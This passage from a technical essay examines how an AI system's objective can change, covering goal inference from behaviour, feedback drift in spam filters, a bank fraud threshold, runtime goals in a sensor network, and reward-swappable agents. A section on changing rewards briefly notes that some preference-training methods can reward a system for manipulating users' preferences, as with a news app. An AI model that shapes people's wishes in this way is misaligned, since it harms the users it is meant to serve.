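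No test of this kind could detect the managers' change of mind, because the payments follow the same distribution before and after it. An adaptation loop that monitors the payments can therefore respond correctly when fraud becomes rarer, but it will do nothing when a missed fraud becomes less costly.

### Inferring goals from conduct

The bank's decisions alone don't reveal how bad it considers each kind of error, either. An outsider who sees which payments the bank flags, and can work out L(x) for each, will find the cut-off of 12.25. Suppose the true fraud rate is 2%. The bank may have the rate right and consider a missed fraud four times as bad as a false alarm. Or it may wrongly believe the rate is 0.9% and consider a missed fraud nine times as bad. It would flag the same payments in both cases, although in the second it would want to hear about its mistake.

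The outsider might learn more by watching the bank in countries with other fraud rates. If the bank's cut-off never moved, the outsider could conclude that it was ignoring the local rate. But a bank with a cost ratio of nine that underestimates the odds of fraud by the same factor everywhere will flag the same payments in every country as an accurate bank with a ratio of four.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They assume that an observer knows a person's entire policy, the rule by which the person chooses an action in each situation. From the policy alone, the observer has to work out two unknowns. One is a reward function, which gives a number for how much the person values each action in each situation. The other is the planner, which is whatever turns those values into actions,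 including any biases and errors.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever the reward. So if the observer assumes nothing about how well a person plans, the person's behaviour rules out no reward function. A fraud analyst who catches many thieves might want to stop fraud and be good at it, or she might want fraud to succeed and get every decision backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

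Preferring simpler explanations gives the observer little reason to reject the absurd second story about the analyst. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, the absurd story is almost as simple as the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs, one to what the analyst wants and one to how she plans. Other odd explanations are also short, such as that she wants nothing and acts from a fixed list of habits, or that her only wish is to do exactly what she does.

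They go further and argue, less convincingly, that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than these odd ones. They point out that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple theory for a very long time. This suggests that the reasonable explanation is long, but it doesn't show that a shorter way of producing the same behaviour exists. Human behaviour is intricate too, and the shortest program for it might well compute it from people's actual wishes and biases. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on this point. A strict preference for shorter programs might still favour the reasonable explanation by a few symbols, but such a small difference would be weak grounds for deciding what somebody wants.

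### What added assumptions recover

People work out each other's goals all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. Given such assumptions, behaviour can reveal a lot about a person's goals.

The simplest assumption is that the decision maker estimates the probabilities correctly and minimises expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that an observer who also knows the probabilities can then find the threshold, and therefore the cost ratio, to any precision. They also give the number of decisions needed. Suppose one payment in a thousand has a fraud probability up to 0.02 above the bank's threshold, and another one in a thousand has a fraud probability up to 0.02 below it. About 3,700 observed decisions are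 enough to locate the threshold to within 0.02 with 95% confidence.

People's decisions reveal how they weigh competing goals when the right answer is uncertain. Everybody would release a traveller from quarantine after a perfectly reliable negative test, so the release doesn't show how anyone weighs public health against freedom of movement. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if the right answer is always certain, no number of decisions will reveal how the decision-maker weighs one kind of error against another.

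Their method also allows for some errors. An emergency doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the observer knows which tests the doctor ignores, recovering the costs is about as easy as before. If not, the observer needs to see more decisions, and a further technical condition has to hold. But an observer who assumes only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible can't recover the exact costs, even from unlimited data. To correct for someone's errors, the observer has to know roughly what form they take.

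Varied environments help in a similar way. An agent that acts over a long period may have the same best policy under many reward functions, because a later penalty can cancel an earlier bonus. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) considers two experts who share a reward function but work in environments that respond differently to the same actions. If these dynamics differ enough, which an observer can check with a calculation, the experts' policies determine the reward function except for an added constant. This again assumes that both experts act optimally, under a definition of optimal that also favors varied actions.

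They also prove that no number of experts is enough if the environment includes something that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather. A farmer who loves sunshine for its own sake and a farmer who cares only about the harvest will sow and reap in the same way, since neither can control the sun. The difference would affect what they do only if one of them could move to another climate.

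*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to real decisions by New York City judges, who choose whether to release defendants before trial based partly on the risk that they will not return to court. If a judge detains someone who looks low-risk, she may have misjudged the risk, weighed the costs of detention differently for that sort of defendant, or noticed something in the courtroom that the records leave out. Rambachan shows that without further assumptions, some combination of preferences and private information can explain any pattern of decisions.

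He then adds two assumptions. The first is that certain characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, affect a judge's estimate of the risk but not her preferences. The second, based on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, puts bounds on how many of the detained defendants would have failed to appear. Under these assumptions, at least 20% of judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic errors in predicting risk. The finding depends on the first assumption. A judge might want to punish people for having missed court in the past, whatever their risk now, and no data on releases could rule that out.

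Knowing an agent's goal doesn't settle its beliefs either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Observers know what outcome it is maximising, and it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its present patients. It then gets patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different internal models fit everything the observers have seen. Under one, the second treatment works for 80% of the new patients and the first for 20%. Under the other, the second works for 40% and the first for 80%. The observers therefore can't tell which treatment the system will choose. The paper also shows that in other cases past behaviour does rule out some choices.

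A language model's drives and beliefs are often both uncertain. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals, whose drives are usually clear enough for an observer to infer their beliefs. A dog that heads for an unattended plate presumably wants the food and believes that it is there.

Even so, inferring goals can work well in a limited setting. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) describes a navigation task in which agents' motivations could be inferred from their actions almost perfectly, but their belief systems could be inferred less than half the time. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns an observer who assumes nothing about how the agent plans. It suggests that the problem is often manageable with sensible assumptions, and some engineers use such assumptions to build systems that infer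 people's preferences.

### When changed wishes leave traces in the data

The argument so far depends on data that the costs do not influence, but they do influence much real data. When people change their minds about what they want from a system, they complain, label things differently or give lower ratings. In Bayes' theorem, p(D | c) then varies with *c*, so the data carries information about what people want. This is a serious objection because many AI systems collect such data continuously.

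Email spam is a good test because users' idea of spam changes. Suppose a shop sends a weekly newsletter to customers who ticked a box to receive it. In January, 2% of them click "report spam". By June, after months of similar newsletters from other shops, 30% do, although the newsletter hasn't changed. If the filter trains on users' reports, it will learn to move the newsletter to the spam folder without anyone changing its code.

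The data has not given the filter a new objective. The filter's designers had already decided that "spam" would mean whatever users report as spam, so its specified objective was to predict those reports, and in June it is still predicting them. Only the relation between input and correct output has changed, which is a kind of drift that an adaptive system can handle.

Another company might define spam as bulk email that the recipient never asked for, and pay staff to label examples by that rule. Its staff would label the newsletter as legitimate in both January and June. The same clicks would count as errors by users who couldn't find the unsubscribe link, and the engineers would try to keep them out of the training data. A third company might treat a report as a request to unsubscribe, and stop the newsletter only for the people who clicked.

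All three companies have the same reports and treat them differently. With more reports, they could measure precisely how many people click the button, but they still couldn't determine whether a click should count as a definition, an error or a request. To use the formula, a company needs a value for p(D | c), the chance of seeing these clicks if users want a given thing, and that requires an assumption about how wishes lead to clicks. Data can test parts of this assumption. For example, the company could survey users about what they had in mind when they clicked. It would still have to decide whether the answers should guide the filter, and what to do when users want different things.

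Complaints raise the same difficulty. Suppose complaints about legitimate email in the spam folder rise from 100 a week to 200. The filter may be making twice as many errors, or users may be twice as likely to complain about each one. The company can find out which by checking a sample of filtered email. If the number of errors has not changed, users may mind them more than they did, which would be a reason to change how heavily the objective penalizes these errors. Or the company may have just made the complaint form more visible, in which case the penalty should stay the same.

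A reinforcement learning agent also gets its objective from its designers, who decide before it receives any rewards that it should maximise them. If people start giving different rewards, the agent's behaviour will change to suit them, but it will still be maximising reward. This looks like the hardest case for the argument because the agent receives its reward as a stream of numbers while it works.

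An AI system can also change the wishes it is supposed to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this formally by letting a person's reward function shift over time, so the same event can score differently before and after the shift. A reader might begin using the news app to follow politics and, after a year of angry headlines, come to prefer them. The app has served her badly by her original preferences but serves her well by her present ones. Even with complete data on both, the publisher still has to choose which to go by. The choice affects what the app learns to do, because some existing methods of training AI to follow people's preferences can reward a system for influencing those preferences in questionable ways.

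Once somebody has decided what to treat as evidence of people's wishes, new data can help a system keep up as those wishes change. An email filter that trains on users' reports can follow their changing taste for years with no further instructions. But if the email company starts selling its filter to employers who want no shopping newsletters in staff inboxes, it has to change what the filter learns from, just like the news publisher that wants to start selling subscriptions.

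## What a changed objective does to a system's functional state

How much of a system engineers have to rebuild depends mostly on what the new objective requires that the old one didn't. The bank can change its objective by editing one number, but the email company can't. Even for the bank's fraud classifier, the amount of rebuilding would depend on whether managers changed the weights on quantities it already estimates, added a criterion, or gave it a new target.

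### New weights

The threshold moved from 0.1 to 0.2 because the managers changed their minds about missed frauds. The classifier estimates the probability of fraud without using the costs, so everything it had learned about fraud was still useful. ISO/IEC TS 25058 lists the cut-off threshold among a model's "final settings" and recommends that evaluators define these settings with the business users. New cost weights therefore affect a setting that the standard already leaves to people.

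Most of the test evidence survives too. Suppose the bank's test set has 10,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, and gives these results:

| Threshold | False alarms | Missed frauds | Total cost if a missed fraud costs 9 | Total cost if a missed fraud costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 540 | 40 | 900 | 700 |
| 0.2 | 370 | 70 | 1,000 | 650 |

The acceptance report for the old system gives a cost of 900. That figure no longer applies, but evaluators can calculate the new one, 650, from the same payments and labels.

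This is only easy if the classifier's probabilities are accurate near the new threshold. If the managers decided that a missed fraud was 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would drop to 0.001, and the classifier would have to distinguish a risk of one in 500 from one in 2,000. A test set with 200 frauds is too small to show whether it can. The change would also be harder if the engineers had built the old trade-off between errors into the mix of training examples and kept only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, because they would have to retrain it.

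### An added criterion

Now suppose the bank decides that it also minds leaving people stranded, such as a traveller at a petrol station whose only card stops working. Let *s* be the chance that a customer has no other way to pay, and suppose the bank considers stranding someone 20 times as bad as an ordinary false alarm, on top of the false alarm itself. With the original cost of 9 for a missed fraud, it should flag a payment when

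p × 9 > (1 − p) × (1 + 20s)

If two payments each have a 15% chance of being fraudulent, the left side is 1.35 for both. For a customer in her local supermarket, with *s* = 0.01, the right side is 1.02, so the bank flags the payment. For a traveller with *s* = 0.05, the right side is 1.70, so the bank lets the payment through.

The estimate of *p* is as good as before, but the fraud records contain nothing about *s*, so the engineers need a second predictor with labels from another source, perhaps a survey of customers whose cards failed. They also need to monitor it separately, because people may stop carrying cash even if thieves' behaviour doesn't change. The bank now replaces its single threshold with one that rises with *s*, from about 0.12 for the supermarket customer to 0.18 for the traveller.

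### A new target

The classifier looks for payments that the account holder did not authorise. Suppose the bank now wants it to catch scams, in which somebody deceives the account holder into making the payment herself. The old records label these payments as legitimate, which was correct under the old definition. Many of the old features also stop being useful. A strange device or an unusual location can reveal a thief, but in a scam the real customer is using her own phone at home. The bank might need new features, such as whether she was on a long call when she paid.

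The old test set is now misleading as well as incomplete. Every scam that a new classifier caught would count as a false alarm, so catching more scams would lower its score.

For the bank's classifier, the effects of the three changes are roughly as follows. (Calibrated probabilities are ones that match real frequencies, so that about 15% of the payments with *p* = 0.15 turn out to be fraudulent.)

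| | New weights | Added criterion | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities | Survive | Survive, but the bank also needs estimates of *s* | Still describe unauthorised payments, but not scams |
| Threshold | Lapses, and a formula gives the new one | Lapses, because the cut-off now depends on *s* | Lapses until there are new probabilities |
| Features | Survive | Survive, with additions | Some survive |
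| Training labels | Survive | Survive for fraud, but none exist for *s* | Lapse wherever they call a scam legitimate |
| Drift alarms | Survive for inputs; an alarm on the share of payments flagged needs a new baseline | Survive for *p*; *s* needs its own | Alarms based on errors lapse with the labels |
| Test set | Survives | Lacks any record of who was stranded | Lapses until somebody relabels it |
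| Acceptance evidence | Needs recalculating from stored results | Covers only the fraud half of the job | Lapses |

The drift alarms are easy to overlook. In the test set, moving the threshold to 0.2 lowers the share of flagged payments from 7% to 5%. An alarm that monitors this share may go off on the day of the change, even though the payments are the same as the day before.

### Why "potentially"

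These differences justify the word "potentially" in the standard's note, and the subcommittee's other specification, TS 8200, helps make that word more exact. TS 8200 calls a state stable when the system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same for a specified period, within a tolerance that can depend on business requirements. A drop in flagged payments from 7% to 5% might be within one bank's tolerance and outside another's, so the same change of weights could count as routine tuning at the first bank and as a new state at the second.

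TS 8200 also recommends that people be able to put a system into each of its states through "a set of defined operations", and that designers identify the acceptable target states during development. Moving a threshold is one such operation. No such operation will make the bank's classifier detect scams, so the engineers have to build a state that nobody identified when they designed the system. "Transform" is a fair word for that, even if most of the old parameters turn out to be reusable. The committee doesn't draw this connection, but this reading fits the note better than a count of changed parameters would.

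### Adding a latency goal to a running network

Weyns and Iftikhar ran DeltaIoT, the campus sensor network, for 12 hours with its original goals for packet loss and energy. Then, without shutting it down, they added the goal of keeping average latency below 5% of the cycle time, or 28.5 seconds for cycles of nine and a half minutes. Latency here is the share of a cycle that packets spend waiting in the network. It is 0% if every packet arrives in the cycle in which a sensor produced it, and 100% if every packet arrives a cycle late.

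Each sensor has only 40 sending slots per cycle, so packets that don't fit wait in a queue until the next cycle. The original goals set no limit on waiting, so the planner could save energy by routing a lot of traffic through one busy sensor.

The loop already had models that predicted packet loss and energy use for each configuration, but none for latency. The designers built one in which the sensors take turns to send their packets onward. When the gateway's turn comes, the model compares the number of packets still in queues with the total. The loop runs this simulation 30 times for each configuration and averages the results. The designers chose 30 in advance, using experiments to find how many runs would give a standard error of about 0.5%.

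Weyns and Iftikhar also had to change the loop itself to add the latency goal. A new goal usually requires extending the monitor to track relevant data, which for latency means the delays and the state of the queues. They gave the analyser one function that checks whether latency is over the limit and another that checks whether any sensor's queue is full, and it now runs the latency model along with the other two models. The planner now also discards configurations that don't meet the latency goal. In one cycle they describe, the new planner chose a configuration with an expected latency of 4.8%, whereas without the new goal it would have chosen one with 14.9%.

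(The goal changed slightly on its way into the program. The requirement says "less than 5%", but the code accepts exactly 5%. This makes no practical difference here, but it is a small example of how a specified objective can differ from what people asked for.)

Before installing the new loop, the designers checked its logic again with a model checker, a program that explores the states a design can reach. They replaced the real network with simple stand-ins and tested properties such as whether the executor always carries out the planner's steps and whether the loop can get stuck. They reused the original list of properties, and the checks took 2.12 seconds on average. These checks can't show whether the latency model predicts real delays correctly, which is a reason to test on the physical network as well.

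The last task was to swap the loops while the network was running. An operator loads the new version, and an update manager waits for a quiescent state, in which no part of the loop is partway through its work. In DeltaIoT, this means that the monitor, analyser, planner and executor are all waiting for a signal to start. If the software swapped the loops mid-cycle, the new executor might receive half of a plan that the old planner had made. Once the loop is quiescent, the software halts it, saves its state, and queues incoming signals. It then loads the new loop, copies the values of the variables that both versions share, and gives the new variables starting values. The new loop starts, processes the queued signals in the order they arrived, and then runs as normal.

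The network then ran for another 12 hours:

| | Before the latency goal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean latency (share of cycle time) | 18.6% | 0.00% |
| Mean packet loss | 5.78% | 7.10% |
| Mean energy use | 12.47 coulombs | 12.72 coulombs |
| Time to evaluate the configurations | 24.29 seconds | 46.22 seconds |

Latency fell from about 106 seconds to a level too low to measure. Energy use rose by 2%, and packet loss rose but stayed under its limit of 10%. This is a good result, but it comes from a single run of each version, one after the other. If the first run was by day and the second by night, fewer people would have set off the motion sensors during the second, and the queues would have been shorter even without the change. It's also odd that latency fell so far below 5%, since the planner gets no benefit from going below that. The latency model may overestimate latency, in which case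 the loop is using slightly more energy than it needs to.

The first version of the loop was adapting well the whole time. It kept packet loss under its limit and used little energy, but packets waited nearly two minutes on average, and more cycles would not have changed that. By the original goals, the new version is slightly worse, because it uses more energy and those goals do not count shorter delays as an improvement.

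### What the designers had to do

People did most of the work in this change. They turned the stakeholders' request into a numerical goal, designed the latency model, rewrote the loop and decided which states were quiescent. They also wrote the rules for handling buffered messages and transferring the old loop's state. In 2019, Weyns and Iftikhar described these last two problems as specific to each application and wrote that "in general" they "cannot be solved without human intervention". An AI coding agent could probably do much of this programming now, but the stakeholders would still have to supply the 5% figure.

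The case was also favourable because Weyns and Iftikhar had planned the latency goal from the start, and the network's software already reported latency to the loop before any goal used it. Their method doesn't cover goals that require changes to the network itself. If the campus had wanted a limit on something that no sensor measured, such as air quality, someone would have had to install new hardware. Weyns and Iftikhar describe changing the managed system and its loop together as an open problem.

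In *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, Dusparic and Cardozo (2021) describe what a learning system would need to change its own goals while running. It would have to recognise that it can't meet a goal, judge whether meeting it partly is better than failing, and then find a substitute or ask a person for one. It would also need a new learning process to suit the new goal. They expected this to take significant research progress, because work on changing even one part of a learning process at runtime, such as how the system represents its surroundings, was at an early stage. The paper is a five-year-old position paper without experiments, but its point about the learning process holds for the bank, because a scam detector needs its own labels and measure of error, whoever sets them up.

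### How much of a trained network survives

DeltaIoT's designers could keep the packet-loss and energy models because these were separate components. A neural network has no obvious boundary between what it has learned about the world and how it has learned to use that knowledge, but researchers can still compare its parameters before and after a change of objective.

Developers first train language models to predict the next word in a text. Later, they often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the objective is a reward for good answers. This completely changes the specified objective but leaves most of the network unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in one model, trained with a method called PRIME, 72% of the parameters never changed, 8% changed in ways that cancelled out, and the remaining 20% accounted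 for the whole difference between the model before and after reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether training only that fifth of the parameters is enough, by repeating the training on the original model with the same data and all other parameters frozen. The paper reports that, under two training methods, the resulting model matches the abilities of the fully trained one and in some cases slightly exceeds them. The changes are spread through the whole network, with 60% to 90% of the weights in each layer staying the same, so an engineer couldn't locate the new objective in a single layer.

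These figures are a limited measure of reuse. The researchers could identify the important fifth only after the full training, so nobody could use this method to choose in advance what to keep. Computers also store parameters with limited precision, so some of the "unchanged" ones may have had updates too small to register. Above all, reinforcement learning usually starts from a model that can already do part of what it will be rewarded for, so a bank whose classifier has no information about phone calls should expect to reuse less.

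Even so, the results suggest that the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of how much a system has been transformed. The objective changed completely, but about 80% of the parameters ended with their original values. Retraining on new data for the same objective can change every parameter.

A network can also forget when it learns a new task, and an average score may hide this. Suppose a language model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after further training. It may have kept the same 70, or it may have lost 15 and gained 15 others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore compares the answers to each question before and after a stage of training. It counts a question as forgotten if the answer went from right to wrong, and as "backward transfer" if it went from wrong to right.

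Both counts need a correction for luck. If a model guesses on 40 four-option questions both before and after training, on average it will get 40 × ¼ × ¾ = 7.5 of them right the first time and wrong the second, and so appear to have forgotten answers it never knew. The paper's measures subtract the changes that guessing would produce. An organisation that gives an existing model a new task but wants to keep using it for the old one can learn more from this kind of count than from the pass rate on the old task, because the 15 lost questions might include the ones the organisation most relied on.

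The network may also become less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary) on several languages and tested how well they could still learn a held-out Vietnamese task. Models of every size lost some plasticity. The loss began later in larger models, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time before it began.

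The loss also appeared when the mix of languages stayed the same throughout. This suggests that a network can become less able to take on a new objective just by training for a very long time on the old one. A system that has adapted continuously and very well might then be a poor starting point for a different job. However, the models in the study are tiny by current standards, and engineers who have saved an early copy of a network can go back to it.

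*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) is more optimistic. It questions whether the abrupt task switches in many earlier experiments resemble real change, which is often gradual, as in the evolution of a language. It also reports that interpolation and task sampling effectively reduce the loss of plasticity when changes really are abrupt, such as moving a robot to a new environment. A change of objective is usually abrupt because it applies from a set date, but engineers may still be able to introduce the new task to the network in stages, provided that evaluators judge the finished system by the new objective alone. The finding about an unchanging mix of languages suggests that gradual training will not always be enough.

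### Whether large drift does the same

Drift can disrupt a system as much as a new objective can. If thieves adopted an entirely new method, the bank might need to add new labels and features and retrain every parameter, which is far more work than moving a threshold to suit new managers. If the note in TS 25058 is about how deeply a change disturbs the functional state, then its distinction between drift and a new objective seems misplaced.

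A natural reply is that people can measure a repair by the old standard after drift, however severe, but need a new standard after a change of objective. In the bank's case, thieves with a new method are still making payments that the account holder did not authorise, so staff can label those payments by the old rule. The bank can then compare the total cost of errors before the new method appeared, when the drift was at its worst, and after retraining.

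The drift experiment by Gheibi and Weyns supports this reply, at least at first. They scored the network throughout with one formula:

utility = 0.2 × (energy score) + 0.8 × (packet-loss score)

The packet-loss score falls linearly from 1 at no loss to 0 at total loss. Before the drift, the loop with its original regions had an average utility of 0.85. After the drift, the version without an operator's feedback scored 0.58, the version with feedback 0.80, and the ideal classifier 0.81. Packet loss explains most of the difference. A loss of 38% contributes 0.8 × 0.62 = 0.50 to the utility, and a loss of 18% contributes 0.66. The formula stayed the same, so the scores before and after the drift are comparable. Without feedback, the drift lowered utility by 0.27, and feedback recovered 0.22 of that.

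The same formula would be useless for judging the latency update. The rise in packet loss from 5.78% to 7.10% would lower that part of the score from 0.754 to 0.743. The higher energy use could lower the total further but not raise it, and removing a delay of nearly two minutes would not improve the score. An evaluator who used the formula would therefore advise the campus to undo the update.

But Gheibi and Weyns had two ways to judge the system's choices, and only their own formula remained usable after the drift. The loop used the stakeholders' ranking of regions, which left out the new ones. Because utility scores depend on the curves and weights that somebody has chosen, the researchers also introduced a measure that compares the rank of each chosen configuration with the rank of the ideal classifier's choice. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible choices. After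 the drift it was 0.54 without the operator and 0.06 with the operator. Calculating either number required a ranking of all five regions, and the stakeholders' original ranking lacked two of them because they did not exist yet.

The reply therefore works as long as the old measure covers the new conditions. A formula that gives a value to every possible level of packet loss covers them automatically, but a ranking of known cases doesn't.

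The reply also supports the note's conclusion better than the committee's own reason does. New weights change the objective but hardly disturb the system, while a new method of theft can disturb nearly everything in the system without changing the objective. Engineers can therefore use the extent of the disturbance to judge how much work they have to do, but not whether the objective has changed. To determine that, they need to ask whether the people responsible for the system would still accept a score under the old rule.

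Suppose a bank uses a classifier to catch unauthorised payments. Its customers start letting AI assistants shop for them, and an assistant misreads a request and buys the wrong flight. The customer authorised the assistant but not the flight. This began as drift, because a new kind of payment appeared in the data without anyone at the bank changing a goal. But the bank's rule on unauthorised payments doesn't clearly cover this case, and until the bank extends it, nobody can say whether the classifier was right to let the payment through.

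## Systems built to accept a new objective

A thermostat has a dial that lets people set a new target temperature. Reinforcement learning researchers have built agents that accept new objectives in a similar way, though the objectives are far more complicated. A person can supply a new reward function and get suitable behaviour without retraining the agent. Such an agent can respond to a new objective immediately but still fail when its environment changes, for example when a door is moved. Other agents learn in detail how their surroundings work but adapt poorly to a changed reward.

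### Storing where actions lead

The value of an action is the total reward that an agent can expect after taking it. The simplest agents learn a value for each action and store nothing else. An agent with a *successor representation*, an idea that Peter Dayan published in 1993, instead stores how often it expects to visit each state, meaning each situation it can be in. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines this table of expected visits as

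M(s, s′) = E[Σ γ^t × I(s_t = s′)], summed over time steps t, starting from state s

Here I is 1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later visits count for less. At 0.9, a visit three steps ahead counts as 0.73. If M has a row for each action and *r* lists the reward in each state, the values of the actions are

Q = M × r

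The agent's knowledge of its surroundings is in M, and the objective is in *r*.

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway and can go left or right. Going left leads to room A with probability 0.9 and to room B with probability 0.1, and going right does the reverse. Room A pays 10 and room B pays nothing. Ignoring the discount, left is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and right is worth 1. Now suppose that either the rewards or the doors swap:

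| | M for "left" (A, B) | Rewards (A, B) | Agent's values (left, right) | True values (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.9, 0.1 | 10, 0 | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| Rewards swap | 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 10 | 1, 9 | 1, 9 |
| Doors swap | 0.9, 0.1 (out of date) | 10, 0 | 9, 1 | 1, 9 |

When the rewards swap, the agent multiplies the same M by the new *r* and gets the right answer without taking a step. *Reward Bases* calls this "instantaneous reward revaluation". When the doors swap, the agent keeps going left until it has relearned M. An agent that had stored only the values 9 and 1 would need new experience in both cases, because it has no record of which room the 10 came from.

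Relearning M can be slow. After each move from a state *s* to a state *s′*, the agent typically updates one row:

new row for s = (1 − α) × old row for s + α × (1 in column s, plus γ × row for s′)

The step size α is small. Each update changes only the row for the state the agent has just left, so moving a door at the far end of a building affects the rows for states near the entrance only after the agent has walked the route again, perhaps several times.

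M can also give wrong values after some changes of reward, because the expected visits depend on the agent's policy and a new reward may call for a different one. Suppose room A contains a chest and a cupboard, and the agent has always opened the chest because the prize of 10 was inside. M then has 0.9 in the chest's column for "left" and 0 in the cupboard's. If somebody moves the prize to the cupboard, M × r gives "left" a value of 0, although the agent could walk in, open the cupboard and expect 9. The agent therefore needs more than one stored table when a new objective requires behaviour unlike its past behaviour.

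### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Psychologists use the same contrast to study how people plan. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task in which participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. Suppose pictures 1, 3 and 5 lead to $10, and pictures 2, 4 and 6 lead to $1. In the next phase, participants see only the later part of each sequence, starting from picture 3 or picture 4, with one of two changes:

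| | Sequences in the second phase |
|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | 3 → 5 → $1, and 4 → 6 → $10 |
| Transition revaluation | 3 → 6 → $1, and 4 → 5 → $10 |

Finally, participants choose between pictures 1 and 2, which they have not seen since the first phase. Picture 2 is the right choice after either change.

A person who had stored only values would still choose picture 1 after either change, because its stored value would not have been updated. A person with a successor representation would switch after the reward change, since the stored table still has picture 1 leading to picture 5, and picture 5 now pays $1. After the transition change, the table would still have picture 1 leading to picture 5 and its $10, so that person would choose wrongly. A person who worked through the sequence one step at a time would choose correctly both times.

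In experiments of this kind, people adjust better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, but many adjust to both. This suggests that people use a mixture of stored predictions and step-by-step planning.

Another possible explanation is that people plan every step but revise their beliefs about rewards faster than their beliefs about which state follows which. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* included a simulated learner like this. Its estimate of a reward moved 90% of the way towards each new observation, while its estimate of a transition moved only 30%. After three observations of a change, such a learner has made 99.9% of the correction for rewards but only 66% for transitions. The difference in people's performance is therefore weak evidence that they store a table like M, but better evidence that a good score on one kind of change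 doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

In another condition of the drinking study, the path participants had tended to avoid became the best one, so their earlier choices mattered. This is the problem of the chest and the cupboard, and engineers have to solve it if they want an agent to accept many different objectives.

### Forward-backward models

One solution is to learn expected visits for a whole family of policies. A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent that engineers train on records of movement without any rewards, so that it can later produce a good policy for whatever reward function somebody supplies. In a common type, the forward-backward model, two neural networks together approximate M. The forward network F takes a state *s*, an action *a* and a list of numbers *z* that selects a policy. The backward network B describes the state that the agent might reach:

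M(s, a, s′) under policy z ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × how common s′ is in the data

Training covers many values of *z*. To use the model, a person supplies a reward function *r*, and the computer finds the *z* for that objective by averaging r(s) × B(s) over the states in the stored data. In each state, the agent then takes the action for which F(s, a, z) · z is highest, where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A new objective changes *z* but none of the model's parameters.

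The dial has limits, because a reward function is a good fit only if it lies in the *span* of the features that the model has learned. That means it must be possible to build the reward by multiplying each feature by some weight and adding the results. Suppose a robot's training data covers three positions in a corridor equally, and the model's only feature is how far right the robot is:

| | Left end | Middle | Right end |
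|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for the right end | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Best fit (weight 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward for the middle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Best fit (weight 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fit to the first reward is rough, but it sends the robot the right way. The second reward disappears completely, so the robot has no reason to prefer any position. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the extreme case, in which a reward's projection onto the features "becomes zero". A second feature that was 1 in the middle and 0 at the ends would solve the problem, but only if the model had learned it in advance. Engineers can at least check for the problem by comparing the fitted reward with the original.

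Training can also shrink the span of rewards that the features can express. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) trained features by having a network predict its own description of the next state. A network can succeed at this by giving every state the same description, but then no combination of features can reward one state more than another. In their tests, the descriptions grew more alike, though not identical. Adding a penalty for similarity kept them distinct, and the resulting agents matched or surpassed ones trained by more complex methods.

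Even within its span, a model may not select its best policy for a given reward. Sikchi and colleagues adjusted *z* as agents tried a new task, keeping the trained policy network fixed. The search is fairly quick because *z* has hundreds of numbers, while the policy network has millions. Across 64 simulated tasks, including 45 for a humanoid body, performance rose by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes, so the models had already learned better policies than the first *z* selected. One of the two search methods needs to restart the agent repeatedly from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a physical robot.

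### When the surroundings change instead

A forward-backward model can fail when the objective stays within its span but the dynamics change. Suppose engineers train one on many mazes, half with a door on the left and half on the right, and the agent can observe only its own position. Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) show in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that the model averages the futures from these mazes. The resulting policy may suit none of them and can leave the agent stuck against a wall.

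They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with the best policy:

expected loss ≤ 3R / (1 − γ) × (ε_k + Δ)

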